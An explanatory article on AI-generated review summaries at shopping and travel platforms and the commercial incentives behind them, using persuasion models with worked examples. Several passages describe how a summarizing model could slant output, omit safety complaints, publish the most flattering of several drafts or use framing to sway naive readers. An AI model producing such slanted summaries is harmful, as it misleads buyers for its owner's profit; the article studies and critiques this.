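# The incentives of platforms that use AI to summarize reviews and other information for their users

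## How do AI review summaries work, and how do their owners earn money?

An AI review summary is a short text, usually one paragraph, that a large language model (software that has learned to write from large amounts of text) produces from the reviews of a product, hotel, app or place. Shopping and travel sites usually put it above the reviews. The platform, meaning the firm that owns the summarizer and decides what it shows, often earns money when the reader buys something, so it has a financial interest in what the summary leads people to do.

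A shopper looking at a blender on Wayfair, an American furniture and homeware retailer, sees a box headed "Customers say" above the reviews. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025), by Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues at Wayfair, reproduces the box. In its three sentences, customers "rave about" the blender's power and praise its simple controls and quick cleaning. Some find it "a bit loud", but the quality makes it worth the money. Reviews in the dataset that the team released average 124 characters, so three hundred of them would total about 37,000 characters and take about half an hour to read. The summary is between 300 and 500 characters long. It saves the shopper that half hour but leaves out how many people complained about the noise and how bad it was, and it mentions the complaint only in a clause that leads straight back to praise.

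Amazon announced its AI review summaries, called "review highlights", on 14 August 2023. Hadero and Ivanova (2023), in *Amazon's new fake reviews solution*, reported that the company had begun testing earlier that year and was starting with some mobile shoppers in the United States. Amazon said in its launch post that it had received nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings in the previous year, and that it wanted customers to feel confident in a purchase decision, "even if that decision is not to make the purchase". It soon extended the feature to the United Kingdom, India, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. Tripadvisor also introduced hotel summaries in 2023, Apple later added review summaries to its App Store with iOS 18.4, and GetYourGuide, a marketplace for tours and activities, began showing them to travelers in spring 2026.

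### From several hundred reviews to one paragraph

Wayfair's engineers have published the fullest account of how they summarize reviews, including outlines of their prompts. Amazon, Apple and Tripadvisor have described their systems in less detail. The four systems have different components but follow roughly the same steps. They select reviews, find the common themes, score the sentiment on each theme and write a summary paragraph.

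Platforms first choose which reviews to summarize. Amazon uses only reviews from verified purchases, while Apple's technical post on the App Store describes filtering out spam, profanity and fraud. Wayfair waits until a product has ten reviews and passes at most 200 to the model that writes the summary. If there are more, the software samples them at random, weighting each combination of theme and sentiment by how often it occurs, so that the sample keeps roughly the balance of the whole. Boytsov and colleagues add that the same framework permits sampling by "business criteria". Their examples, recent reviews and verified purchasers, are fairly harmless, but a platform could favor positive reviews in the same way.

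Next, Wayfair's model lists up to five themes, or "aspects", for each review, such as comfort or assembly. Because people phrase things in many ways, these lists contained 178,054 distinct aspects. A second prompt merges the rarer ones into broader terms ("shipping speed" and "packaging condition" both become "delivery"), which reduced the number to 19,014. The summary uses the five aspects that reviewers mention most often.

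That last rule ranks by frequency, with no separate weight for severity. Suppose 20 of a heater's 2,000 reviewers report that it caught fire. Because only 1% of reviews mention fire, the summary would probably leave it out in favor of more common topics such as color, size and ease of assembly. The merging step might instead file those reports under "quality", where positive comments would probably outnumber them. In Wayfair's data, 90% of all mentions of quality were positive. The summary could therefore omit the fires without anyone deciding to hide them.

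Apple and Tripadvisor choose the topics of their review summaries differently. Apple's software names topics freely, then gives lower priority to anything outside the app itself, so a complaint about cold food counts for less in the summary of a food-delivery app. This is sensible for readers who want to know about the app, but less so for those who care about the food. Tripadvisor began with a fixed list of attributes, such as cleanliness and location. According to *Revolutionizing Travel Reviews* (Varuni G. and Raja H., 2024), the company took these attributes from a survey of 6,000 users, trained software to find quotations about each one, and built the overall summary from the attribute summaries. This design has no obvious way to include a danger that fits none of the attributes.

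Wayfair uses a language model to label the sentiment about each aspect in each review as positive, mixed or negative. Amazon uses older and cheaper machine-learning methods for this. According to *Going beyond AI assistants*, a May 2025 post from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, these methods score sentiment and pick out keywords, and small language models only write the text. Shoppers see the scores as a green check mark, an orange minus sign or a neutral gray. Someone has to choose how many complaints turn a green mark gray, and the post gives no figure. Tripadvisor showed a single word for each attribute, as in "Cleanliness: Immaculate", to represent the majority view, which can leave out a large and unhappy minority.

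At this point, Apple adds its own check by selecting statements that agree with the app's overall star rating. This should stop a few vivid complaints from dominating the summary of a well-liked app. But if fake reviews have raised the rating, the check will also tend to make the summary more positive.

The writing step also leaves room for judgment. Wayfair's prompt template has one slot for "domain-specific instructions" and another for examples, both blank in the published version. The instructions could tell the model to mention every safety complaint, or to end on a positive note. Apple trained its writing model on summaries by human experts, then on pairs of the model's drafts and human-edited versions. This second stage used Direct Preference Optimization, which shifts a model toward the text people prefer in each pair, so the model learns the editors' preferences.

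A summary's wording alone can change the message of the reviews. Wayfair's evaluators compared 341 summaries with the underlying reviews and found no errors in 285. One of the summaries with errors, for an outdoor product, mentioned "minor issues with leaks and misaligned parts", whereas some reviewers had described the product collapsing under light snowfall.

Finally, the owner decides what counts as success. Apple asked human raters whether a summary was safe, faithful to the reviews, well written and helpful to someone deciding on a download. Wayfair also had people check for errors, but the main measure in its live test was the share of visits in which a shopper put something in the cart. That test compared pages with and without a summary, so it is not evidence that Wayfair chooses its wording to increase sales. But a firm that tried many prompts and kept the one that led the most shoppers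 to add something to their carts could end up with flattering summaries even if nobody had asked for them.

Together these decisions make up the summary policy, the rule by which prompts, training and filters turn a set of reviews into the text a reader sees. The platform sets this policy, and sellers have little say in it. In a thread on Amazon's forum, *AI reviews are misleading and damaging our brand*, a seller complained that the highlights had turned one old, harsh review into a major fault of a product rated 4.6. An Amazon employee replied that sellers cannot switch the feature off, but that Amazon's teams audit the output and replace highlights they find inaccurate. The thread does not show whether the seller, who has an obvious interest in the matter, was right about the product.

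### What platforms publish about their rules

No large platform publishes its full policy on summaries, but several have disclosed parts of theirs. Google describes part of its policy on a help page. Booking.com and GetYourGuide answered questions in 2026 from PhocusWire, a travel-industry news site. Tripadvisor gave its rules to the British consumer organization Which? (2026) when it responded to criticism of its summaries. The best current source for Amazon's policy is its customer guide, as it appeared online in late November 2026.

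| Platform | Reviews needed | Period covered | Place of criticism | When no summary appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Accounts conflict | None given | Whatever reviews mention often | Not stated |
| Tripadvisor | A threshold, no figure given | Past 12 months, monthly update | Most common themes, all ratings treated alike | Too few recent reviews, or warnings of incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault |
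| Booking.com | 15 with text | Past three years | Both positive and negative themes | Fewer than 15 text reviews |
| Google Maps | No figure given | Past year, weekly update | "Common sentiment and tips" | Few reviews, or no consistent theme |
| GetYourGuide | No figure given | None given | Always the most common criticism | Not stated |

Sources disagree about whether a product needs a minimum number of reviews to get Amazon's review highlights. In a forum thread about *Appearance of Feature Ratings on a Listing with 8 Reviews*, a staff member told a seller that there is no minimum. eComEngine (2023), a firm that sells software to Amazon merchants, wrote that Amazon requires both a minimum number of reviews and several customers with the same opinion; it last updated that post in December 2024. The seller's question suggests that any minimum was no higher than eight, at least for that listing.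 The current customer guide does not resolve the disagreement.

The period matters more than it may seem to. Imagine a hotel with a steady flow of guests whose kitchen went wrong three months ago. Those three months supply a quarter of the reviews in a one-year window and a twelfth of those in a three-year window. Booking.com's longer window gives small properties enough reviews to summarize, at the price of reacting late when a place declines. (It also reacts late when a bad hotel improves, which its owners will mind more than its guests.)

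Only GetYourGuide promises to include a criticism in every summary. Its director of product told PhocusWire that summaries always include "the most common piece of constructive feedback", which may not be the most serious. The summary for an evening kayaking tour in Split, for example, noted that some people found the tour long and the late hour tiring. Google makes no such promise. Of the six sample summaries on its page for developers, only one mentions anything negative, which is that rooms at a Seattle hotel can be noisy. Google chose these samples as illustrations, so they show that its system normally produces some summaries containing only praise, but not how often it does so.

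Two readers may see different summaries. Booking.com's vice-president for accommodations, David Adamczyk, told PhocusWire that its summaries are meant to cover what is relevant to "the specific traveler searching". Lighthouse, a market-intelligence company for the hotel trade, goes further and gives couples a summary of reviews by other couples.

The companies themselves provided all of these descriptions, several of them through spokespeople replying to a journalist or a critic. A platform can change such a rule at any time without telling anyone.

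### What each kind of income rewards

Booking.com explains its income unusually plainly in *How we work* (2025). Properties pay it a commission on each booking after the guest's stay, and it does not buy or resell rooms itself. Properties in its Preferred Partner Program pay a higher rate, and the size of the commission can affect where a property appears in the search results.

Commission rewards the completed sale. For example, a 15% commission on a €400 stay would earn the platform €60 whether or not the guests enjoyed it. Their disappointment can reduce the platform's income only later and indirectly, for instance if they book elsewhere the next year. Payment after the stay reduces this problem slightly, because Booking.com would earn little or nothing from a summary that led to bookings travelers later canceled.

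GetYourGuide also charges its suppliers commission on bookings, and it describes its summaries differently to travelers and suppliers. GetYourGuide (2026) tells travelers that the summaries are a quick way to learn what past guests loved "and any potential concerns before they book". It tells suppliers in its spring 2026 notes that the same feature helps travelers "decide and book faster". Both descriptions can be true, because a good summary saves time and a traveler with fewer doubts books sooner, but GetYourGuide earns commission only when the traveler books.

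Advertisers pay platforms for users' attention, either to appear or for each click, whether or not the purchase turns out well. Google earns most of its money from advertising and takes no cut of a restaurant bill, so a glowing summary of one restaurant earns it little directly. It needs people to keep opening Google Maps, which gives it a reason to provide summaries they find reliable. But the businesses in those summaries may also be its advertisers, and they want to look good. Google says it will not remove a business summary for being "unclear or negative", though the rule refers to review snippets and editorial summaries, not AI review summaries. Many platforms that charge commission also sell advertising. Booking.com, for example, puts an "Ad" badge on properties that have paid for their place in the results.

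Some owners charge users a subscription, typically monthly, as with the paid versions of chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The owner earns more when customers stay, and someone who buys a bad mattress on an assistant's advice has a reason to leave. Of the four kinds of income, subscriptions align the owner's interests most closely with the user's. The alignment is imperfect because people can enjoy advice that flatters them and keep paying for it, and an owner that charges for subscriptions can also take commissions.

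Own-brand sales give a retailer a stake in which product the shopper picks, as well as in whether the shopper buys at all. A retailer that sells its own batteries alongside those of outside sellers keeps the whole profit on its own but only a fee on the others. A slightly more favorable summary of its own batteries, or a slightly less favorable one of a rival's, could shift sales to the retailer's brand without misstating anything about either product.

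Most large platforms earn money in more than one of these ways. Amazon uses all four. It charges outside sellers a fee, sells advertising, collects Prime subscriptions and stocks its own brands, so its incentives can differ from one product page to the next.

### Why a summary is a choice about what to reveal

Review summaries matter largely because buyers can't check some qualities of a product before they buy it. A photograph shows the color of a rug well enough, but a hotel guest learns about the mattress, the noise and the kitchen only after paying. Economists call something an experience good when the buyer learns its quality or fit only after purchase, and a hotel stay is the standard example. Most products have both kinds of qualities. A blender's description gives its size, but its noise will surprise the buyer unless a review warns them. Whoever summarizes the reviews therefore controls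 much of what buyers can learn before they buy.

Information design is the study of how someone who controls what others learn chooses the rule for which truths to reveal. It differs from the study of lying because the person in control may never state anything false.

A platform can produce very different summaries of the same reviews, depending on how it selects and orders the themes. For example, a hypothetical hotel has 200 reviews from the past year. Of these, 120 praise the location, 90 the staff and 60 the breakfast, while 25 complain of thin walls and 4 report falling ill after eating there. If the platform summarizes the three most common themes, the summary will contain only praise. If it follows GetYourGuide's practice and always adds the most common criticism, the summary will also mention the thin walls. If it puts any report of illness first, the summary will open with the guests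 who fell ill after eating at the hotel. All three summaries would be accurate, but the same family might book after reading the first and not after reading the third.

The third rule may not be the right one. The four guests in 200 may have caught a virus on the plane, or a competitor may have written the reviews, in which case the hotel loses business unfairly and travelers miss a good place to stay. Any rule that produces a one-paragraph summary will leave out most of the material. Juanjo Rodriguez, chief AI officer at Lighthouse, told PhocusWire that nuance is impossible in a review summary because "you don't have the space". A single omission is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. A pattern of omissions that help make the sale is better evidence, although a rule based on frequency can produce that pattern without any bad intent when most reviews are favorable.

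A platform can also choose to show no summary. Tripadvisor removes a hotel's summary when travelers have warned of a serious safety incident, so that the warnings stand out. Travelers who know this rule can treat a missing summary as a reason to read the reviews carefully. Others see a page that looks just like that of a hotel with too few recent reviews to summarize.

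## When does a slanted summary sell more than an accurate one?

A traveler who knows Tripadvisor's rule can learn something even from a missing summary. Bayesian persuasion, the standard model in information design, assumes that every reader has this kind of knowledge. A sender commits to a rule for what to disclose, and a receiver who knows the rule works out what each message implies before acting. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that the sender can gain a great deal even when the receiver reasons this way.

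"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor must report the result of the investigation honestly but decides which investigation to run. A platform is in much the same position if it earns a fixed commission per sale, whatever the product, and decides how reviews are summarized.

Suppose 30% of the products on a shopping site are good and the rest are bad. After paying, a buyer is one unit better off with a good product and one unit worse off with a bad one. Each visitor looks at one product at a fixed price and knows the 30% figure, but can't tell good products from bad ones without help. Visitors therefore buy only if they think the product is at least as likely to be good as bad.

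Without a summary, nobody buys. If the platform praises only the good products, 30 of every 100 visitors buy, and each gains a unit. If it also praises 3/7 of the bad products, then 30 good products and 30 bad ones out of every 100 receive praise. A reader who knows this policy and sees praise still buys, because the chance that the product is good is 30 in 60, which is just high enough to justify buying. Sales double, but the gains of the 30 buyers who get good products exactly cancel the losses of the 30 who get bad ones.

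| Summary policy | Sales per 100 visitors | Buyers' total gain, in units |
|---|---|---|
| No summary | 0 | 0 |
| Praise only the good products | 30 | 30 |
| Praise the good products and 3/7 of the bad | 60 | 0 |
| Praise everything | 0 | 0 |

If the platform praises a share *q* of the bad products, a praised product is good with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*). Once *q* exceeds 3/7, this probability falls below one half and sales drop to zero. At *q* = 1/2, for example, the probability is 46%.

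Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can lead rational readers to any beliefs that average out to the truth. Here 60% of readers end up thinking the product has a 50% chance of being good and 40% know it is bad, so the average is 30%. The platform does best when buyers are only just convinced, because making them more confident would require giving fewer bad products the same favorable summary as the good ones.

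A platform can slant its summaries less when a bad purchase hurts the buyer more. If the buyer loses three units on a bad purchase, as might happen with a bad hotel on a honeymoon, readers will buy only if the product has at least a 75% chance of being good. The platform can then praise only 1/7 of the bad products, and it sells to 40% of visitors.

### When silence or accuracy pays better

If the share of good products rises to 60%, visitors buy without any summary. All 100 buy, 60 of them are happy with their purchase, and the total gain is 20 units. Accurate summaries would warn off the other 40, which would triple the buyers' gain to 60 units, but the platform would lose 40 sales. The platform therefore does best by revealing nothing, either by showing no summary or by putting the same favorable paragraph on every page. Under Kamenica and Gentzkow's general condition, a sender gains nothing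 from persuasion when the receiver already does what the sender wants.

This may be the more realistic case for a large retailer. Wayfair's reviews were mostly favorable about quality, so many shoppers probably arrive partly persuaded to buy. The platform then has little need to exaggerate and can leave out warnings instead.

Each additional bad sale earns the platform a commission but also costs it money, so accurate summaries are more profitable when that cost exceeds the commission. Suppose again that 30% of products are good, and that the platform earns a $10 commission on each sale but spends $12 on refunds and support whenever a buyer ends up with a bad product. The slanted policy brings in $600 per 100 visitors and loses $360 of it, leaving $240, while accurate summaries bring in $300. If a bad sale costs only $6, the slanted policy leaves $420. The cost could also include lost revenue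 from customers who never come back. A platform that makes sellers pay for returns bears less of the cost and has more reason to slant its summaries.

### What happens when readers cannot see the policy

All of this assumes that readers know the exact policy, including the 3/7, whereas real platforms disclose only parts of theirs. Economists call communication without any commitment "cheap talk". Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compare it with communication under commitment and find that cheap talk persuades nobody in the 30% example. If readers did trust praise, the platform could sell more by praising one more bad product, then another, until it praised them all and praise no longer distinguished good products from bad. Readers who foresee this ignore praise from the start, and sales are zero.

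So the platform itself may gain from proving what its policy is. Kamenica and Lin note that a prosecutor who could commit to a policy, but had to treat identical cases identically, would reveal everything and win 30% of the time instead of never. Similarly, an auditor who could convince shoppers that the summaries are accurate would raise sales from zero to 30 per 100 visitors. Proving that the platform follows the slanted policy would raise them to 60, but a platform seems unlikely to advertise that it praises three-sevenths of its bad products.

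In their main theorem, Kamenica and Lin show that, except in rare borderline cases, a sender benefits from committing to a policy only when the best policy involves randomizing, such as praising some bad products at random. The two variations above fit this result. A platform with 60% good products does best by saying nothing, so it doesn't need commitment. A platform that loses $2 on every sale of a bad product has no motive to praise one, so readers who know its costs can believe it without a commitment.

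Regular shoppers may learn part of a platform's policy, such as that it praises about 60% of its products, without knowing which of those products deserve it. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study senders who cannot change the share of favorable messages without getting caught but can secretly swap which cases receive them. If the platform earns a fixed commission, it gains nothing by praising a bad product in place of a good one, so readers can trust the policy. If bad products paid a higher commission, the platform would move its praise to them, readers would expect this, and nobody would buy. If good products paid more, the platform would have no reason to make that swap, and readers could still trust the policy. A public count of favorable summaries could therefore be enough to sustain trust, but in this example the policy that readers trust is slanted and gives them no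 benefit.

A platform may also keep to its policy only some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that when a sender can influence a supposedly independent report with some probability, the sender's own payoff can drop abruptly as that probability rises. In the running example, suppose a commercial team overrides the policy for a random share of products and praises them all. If that share is at most 3/7, the platform can compensate by making its official policy stricter, and it still sells to 60% of visitors. Above 3/7, the overrides alone put praise on more than 30 bad products in every 100 products. Praise then no longer persuades visitors to buy, even if the official policy is perfectly accurate, and sales fall from 60% of visitors to zero.

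A platform might also generate ten drafts of a summary and publish the most flattering. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a similar case, in which a sender runs one public test and can then run more in private, showing only the results that help. The model fits only loosely, since ten drafts from the same reviews are not ten new tests. If readers are unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, their suspicion can reduce the sender's gains from commitment. This problem doesn't arise when readers choose only whether to buy, because extra good news won't change the decision of a reader who already buys or one who knows the product is bad. It returns when the platform has something more to sell, such as a suite to a guest who would otherwise take the standard room.

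When a platform can't commit to reporting honestly, its comparisons remain more credible than its praise. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a seller of several goods who doesn't care which one sells can credibly tell the buyer which is best. Suppose a chat assistant earns the same commission on two blenders, each with an independent 30% chance of being good. It has no reason to lie about which is better, and the better one is good with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. Every visitor buys because of this honest ranking, but 49 in 100 get a bad blender because the assistant doesn't tell them when both are bad. If one blender paid a higher commission, the ranking would lose its credibility too.

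### Readers who take praise at face value

Few shoppers make this calculation. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) distinguish sophisticated readers, who consider why an algorithm chose to show them certain facts, from naive ones, who treat the selection as if it carried no information. Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two.

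A platform can sell more with slanted summaries than accurate ones if enough visitors are naive. Suppose 40% of visitors are naive and buy whatever the summary praises, and the platform can't prove its policy. The skeptical 60% ignore its praise, so it loses no sales by praising every product. It sells to 40 visitors in 100, compared with 30 if it could prove its summaries were accurate. It therefore has no reason to submit to an audit unless the naive share falls below 30%.

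The naive buyers also do worse than they would with no summary. Their 40 purchases include 12 good products and 28 bad ones, for a loss of 16 units. Buyers broke even under the original slanted policy only because they knew how far to discount the praise.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to summaries like Amazon's. It used real summaries of a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, along with opposite versions that reversed the judgments, so that a camera with fast autofocus became one with slow autofocus. The 278 participants rated each product after reading its description, again after reading either the summary or some customer reviews, and once more after reading the other. Their opinions moved toward the summary's, and negative summaries moved them more than positive ones. A summary also had more influence when people read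 it before the reviews, which is the order shopping sites usually use. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews. They also rated the reviews as more helpful, and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them.

This doesn't prove the participants were naive, since someone with good reason to trust a summary would also follow it. They were also judging an imaginary purchase for a friend. But the stronger effect of negative summaries suggests that a platform could gain more by removing a complaint than by adding praise.

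People can also judge products carefully but overlook how the platform chooses what to offer them. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products. Some of the bad ones are "glossy", meaning that their faults are hidden from the user for a while. A mobile game, for example, may let new players win easily before prompting them to pay. Users know that some products are glossy and correctly update their opinions as they gain experience. But they don't realize that the platform can use other customers' data to identify the glossy products, so they infer nothing from which products it offers them.

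The result depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, pushing glossy products isn't profitable, so the platform uses its data to guide users toward better ones, which benefits both. If it lasts, the platform earns more by offering bad products that look good, and users end up worse off than if it had never had the data. A larger catalog increases the harm because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from. In the longer 2024 version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues note that fully rational users could defeat the strategy by treating any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation.

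How soon buyers notice a product's flaws matters for summaries as well as for a platform's choice of products. Buyers discover a leaking kettle on the first day and a sagging mattress after a year or two. Most slant about kettles would therefore be noticed quickly, while slant about mattresses could stay profitable for a long time. Early reviews add to the problem because people who review a mattress in its first week describe it before it sags, so even a faithful summary of their reviews would make it sound better than it is.

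### How true statements mislead

A platform can mislead naive readers without false praise. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) analyze readers who average whatever evidence they see and never ask how it was selected. In their example, a fifth of the observations are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. A display with equal numbers of each looks balanced and contains only genuine observations, but its average is 6.5. A review summary misleads in the same way if it says that some customers love the product while others are disappointed, when the disappointed customers outnumber the satisfied ones four to one.

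A balanced summary can also be unfairly negative. GetYourGuide's rule of always including the most common criticism helps when many travelers share that criticism. But if only 3 of 200 complained, a summary with one sentence of praise and one of criticism would make a good tour sound doubtful.

Cao and Sun propose tying prominence to individual pieces of evidence. Two advocates with opposite aims each control half the observations, and each observation has its own slot in the display. An advocate can leave a slot empty but can't fill it with something more favorable. The advocate for a high figure then shows only the 9s, filling a fifth of their slots, while the opponent shows only the 4s, filling four-fifths of theirs, and the average comes out at 5. If the advocates could reuse the empty slots, the average would go back to 6.5. A written summary has no empty slots, so a platform that omits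 a complaint can use the space for praise. Printing counts, such as "25 of 200 guests mention noise", would restore some of the lost proportion.

In theory, skeptical readers should see through omissions, but in experiments cited by Cao and Sun, people did so only partly. The theory, which goes back to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, is that readers should treat silence as bad news. A hotel with an excellent breakfast would want its summary to mention it, so readers would conclude that a hotel whose summary left out breakfast had a less than excellent breakfast. Hotels with merely good breakfasts would then want a mention too, and so on, until only the worst breakfasts went unmentioned. This inference is even harder to draw from an AI summary, which may leave out breakfast because it is bad, because few guests mentioned it, or because the paragraph was full.

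Leaving out information can also help readers. In a simulation based on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, Guo and Spiess found that showing ten features, chosen separately for each home, led to smaller errors than showing all 43. Extra facts can mislead readers who draw poor inferences from incomplete information. Guo and Spiess assume that the algorithm's designer shares the reader's goal, and they acknowledge that a designer with other goals could deceive people by not highlighting what matters most. They also prove that a policy that is ideal for sophisticated readers can be arbitrarily bad for naive ones, so even a well-meaning platform may be unable to write one summary that suits everyone.

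Wording adds to the effect of selection. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, readers respond only to how often a message accompanies a good product, so it makes no difference whether a summary says customers "rave about" a blender or "approve of" it. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a sender first chooses a framing, such as a slogan, that shifts the reader's starting belief regardless of the facts, and then discloses information as Kamenica and Gentzkow describe.

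Suppose a site's cheerful house style leads readers to believe that 40% of its products are good, when the true figure is still 30%. They will then accept praise for two-thirds of the bad products. The platform sells to about 77 visitors in 100, and the buyers lose about 17 units in total. Careful reasoning doesn't protect these readers, because they start from the wrong number. It is unclear how far tone can shift beliefs in practice. Dütting and colleagues tested their method on language models standing in for consumers, so their results show that software can search for persuasive framings but are weaker evidence of how people would respond.

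### What limited attention changes

Under the policy that sells to 60% of visitors, readers gain nothing on average from the summary. If reading it took any effort, they would skip it and nobody would buy. To keep them reading, the platform has to make the summary useful enough to justify the effort. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing a tenth of a unit, the platform must cut the number of bad products it praises from 30 per 100 to 20, which lowers its sales from 60 to 50.

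Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, finds a similar effect in a more general setting, where quality varies along a scale and readers differ in their alternatives and in how much effort attention takes. When attention takes a little effort, the sender reveals more than it would if attention took none. When readers' alternatives cluster around one typical value, the sender does best by describing poor products accurately and giving everything above a cutoff the same praise. Readers of such summaries could avoid the worst hotels but couldn't tell a decent one from a superb one.

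On a real product page, though, a shopper can read the summary in seconds but needs much longer to check it against the reviews. Suppose a unit is worth $50 and half an hour of reading reviews costs a shopper $10 worth of time, or 0.2 units. If praise is right only half the time, a shopper would spend 0.2 units on checking to avoid a 50% chance of losing one unit. Everyone would check, and only the 30 good products would sell. To keep shoppers from checking, the platform has to ensure that at least 80% of the products it praises are good. It can then praise only 7.5 bad products per 100 along with the 30 good ones, so it sells to 37.5% of visitors. If checking costs half a unit or more, the platform can go back to selling to 60%.

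Easy access to the reviews therefore restrains the platform even if hardly anyone reads them. The mildly slanted summary is also better for shoppers than no summary. It saves them so much time that they are 0.225 units better off on average, compared with 0.1 if they had to read the reviews themselves.

### Where the example fits AI summaries poorly

A rule that drops the rarer complaints can have the same effect as a prompt asking for praise of 3/7 of the bad products, which no product manager would write. A platform could find the most profitable cutoff for such a rule by testing how different cutoffs affect sales. The test would probably encourage more slant than the model predicts, because shoppers in a two-week trial don't know that the policy has changed and still trust the summaries as much as they did when they were more accurate. Shoppers would lose that trust later, too late to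 affect the results.

The platform in the example also knows which products are good, whereas a real one has only reviews, some of them fake. This difference matters less than it seems because, as Kamenica and Gentzkow note, one can redefine the truth as the best information the sender (here, the platform) could obtain. "Good" would then mean "good according to the reviews", and buyers would suffer from errors in the reviews as well as from any slant.

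The assumption that all buyers are alike is more serious. A loud blender is bad for someone in a small apartment and fine for someone with a large kitchen. *Reputation-based Persuasion Platforms* (Arieli, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2024) defines a persuasion threshold for each type of buyer, which is the largest share of bad products that a sender can recommend before that buyer stops following its advice. Suppose half of all visitors gain two units from a good purchase instead of one, which raises their threshold from 3/7 to 6/7. If everyone sees the same summaries, the platform sells the most by recommending 3/7 of the bad products. It then sells to 60% of both groups, and the keener buyers have a net gain of 0.3 units per visitor. With a separate summary for each group, the platform can recommend 6/7 of the bad products to the keener buyers. It then sells to 90% of them, which raises total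 sales from 60% to 75% but leaves the keener buyers with no net gain.

Arieli and colleagues study a platform that sides with buyers and limits what a separate seller learns about them. A platform that writes the summaries itself already has that information. Personalized summaries can be useful. For example, a couple choosing a hotel may want a summary of what other couples thought. But knowing who is reading would also let a platform work out how much slant each group will tolerate.

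Finally, the example holds prices fixed. If a flattering summary doubles the number of buyers for a product, its seller has a reason to charge more.

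## How do prices and seller fees change the platform's choice?

If the seller can raise the price, the seller and the platform can earn more from accurate summaries than from slanted ones. Suppose a good product is worth $110 to a buyer and a bad one $30, each costs $50 to supply, and 30% are good. At a fixed price of $70, if the platform praises the good products and 3/7 of the bad ones, the seller sells 60 units per 100 visitors, and the two together earn $1,200. If the seller charges $110 and the platform praises only the good products, the seller sells 30 units and the two earn $1,800.

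Under both policies, buyers pay exactly what a praised product is worth to them on average, so the two firms collect the full value of whatever they sell. Each bad product they sell adds $30 to that value and $50 to their costs, so they avoid selling bad products because they would lose $20 on each one.

This argument depends on all buyers being alike. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) shows that a firm whose buyers differ may still urge some of them to buy a product that is worth less to them than it costs to supply. These "inflated" recommendations can be profitable even when every buyer knows the firm's policy and reasons correctly about it.

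### Picky and flexible buyers

Suppose a new hiking boot costs a firm $75 to supply. Flexible buyers are easy to fit and value the boot at $90. Picky buyers value it at $110 if it fits and $30 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Picky buyers can't tell whether the boot will fit before they buy it, but the firm can, perhaps from their past purchases.

The firm sells through a website that gives personal recommendations and through an outlet that gives none. The outlet is less convenient, which for a buyer is equivalent to paying $10 more. The firm sets a price in each channel. Well-matched picky buyers always get a recommendation, and the firm chooses β (beta), the share of badly matched picky buyers who also get one.

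A picky buyer who sees a recommendation knows that the boot fits with probability 1/(1 + β). If β is zero, the boot is worth $110 to that buyer. If β is one, the recommendation carries no information and the boot is worth $70 on average. Somewhere in between, picky buyers with a recommendation value the boot at $90, just as flexible buyers do, and a single price of $90 then suits everyone. Writing H, M and L for the high, middle and low values, the rate that achieves this is

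β* = (H − M) / (M − L) = (110 − 90) / (90 − 30) = 1/3.

At this rate, three out of four picky buyers with a recommendation get a boot that fits, and (3 × $110 + $30) / 4 = $90.

Peitz and Sobolev prove that the firm's best strategy always leads to one of three outcomes. In the inflated recommendations outcome, the firm sets β at 1/3 and sells on the website for $90 to all flexible buyers and to every picky buyer who gets a recommendation. In the inefficient bypass outcome, it recommends honestly, charges $110 on the website, and sells to flexible buyers at the outlet for $80. Nobody gets a bad match, but flexible buyers needlessly buy through a worse channel. In the limited sales outcome, the firm also recommends honestly and charges $110, but doesn't sell to flexible buyers.

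| Strategy | Profit with 30 picky buyers per 100 | Profit with 60 picky buyers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated recommendations | $1,350 | $1,200 |
| Inefficient bypass | $875 | $1,250 |
| Limited sales | $525 | $1,050 |
| Honest recommendations, everyone pays $90 | $1,275 | $1,050 |

The last row would be best for society, but the firm never chooses it. At a price of $90, well-matched picky buyers gain $20 each. The firm earns more by mixing in bad matches, each of which adds $15 of profit, until the losses from bad matches cancel out those gains. Of 30 picky buyers, 15 gain $20 each and 5 lose $60 each, so picky buyers as a group break even.

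Which outcome the firm prefers depends on how many buyers are picky. Inflating wastes $45 on each bad match that it sells, because the boot costs $75 and is worth $30. One picky buyer in six ends up with such a boot, so the waste comes to $7.50 per picky buyer. Bypass wastes $10 of convenience per flexible buyer. The firm collects all the value that remains in either case, so it picks the smaller waste. With *c* for the cost of supply and *d* for the inconvenience of the outlet, it inflates if the share of picky buyers is below

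*k* / (*k* + ½(*c* − L)β*), where *k* is the smaller of *d* and M − *c*.

Here the critical share is 10 / (10 + 7.5), or about 0.57. If the boot cost $85 to supply, the outlet could no longer serve flexible buyers at a profit, and limited sales would replace bypass as the alternative. The critical share would then fall to about 0.35.

Inflation is most tempting when picky buyers, the people it can hurt, are a minority. The firm then mainly wants to sell to the flexible majority at $90, and bad matches let it sell a few more pairs at the same price. When most buyers are picky, the firm would rather give them advice they can rely on and charge $110.

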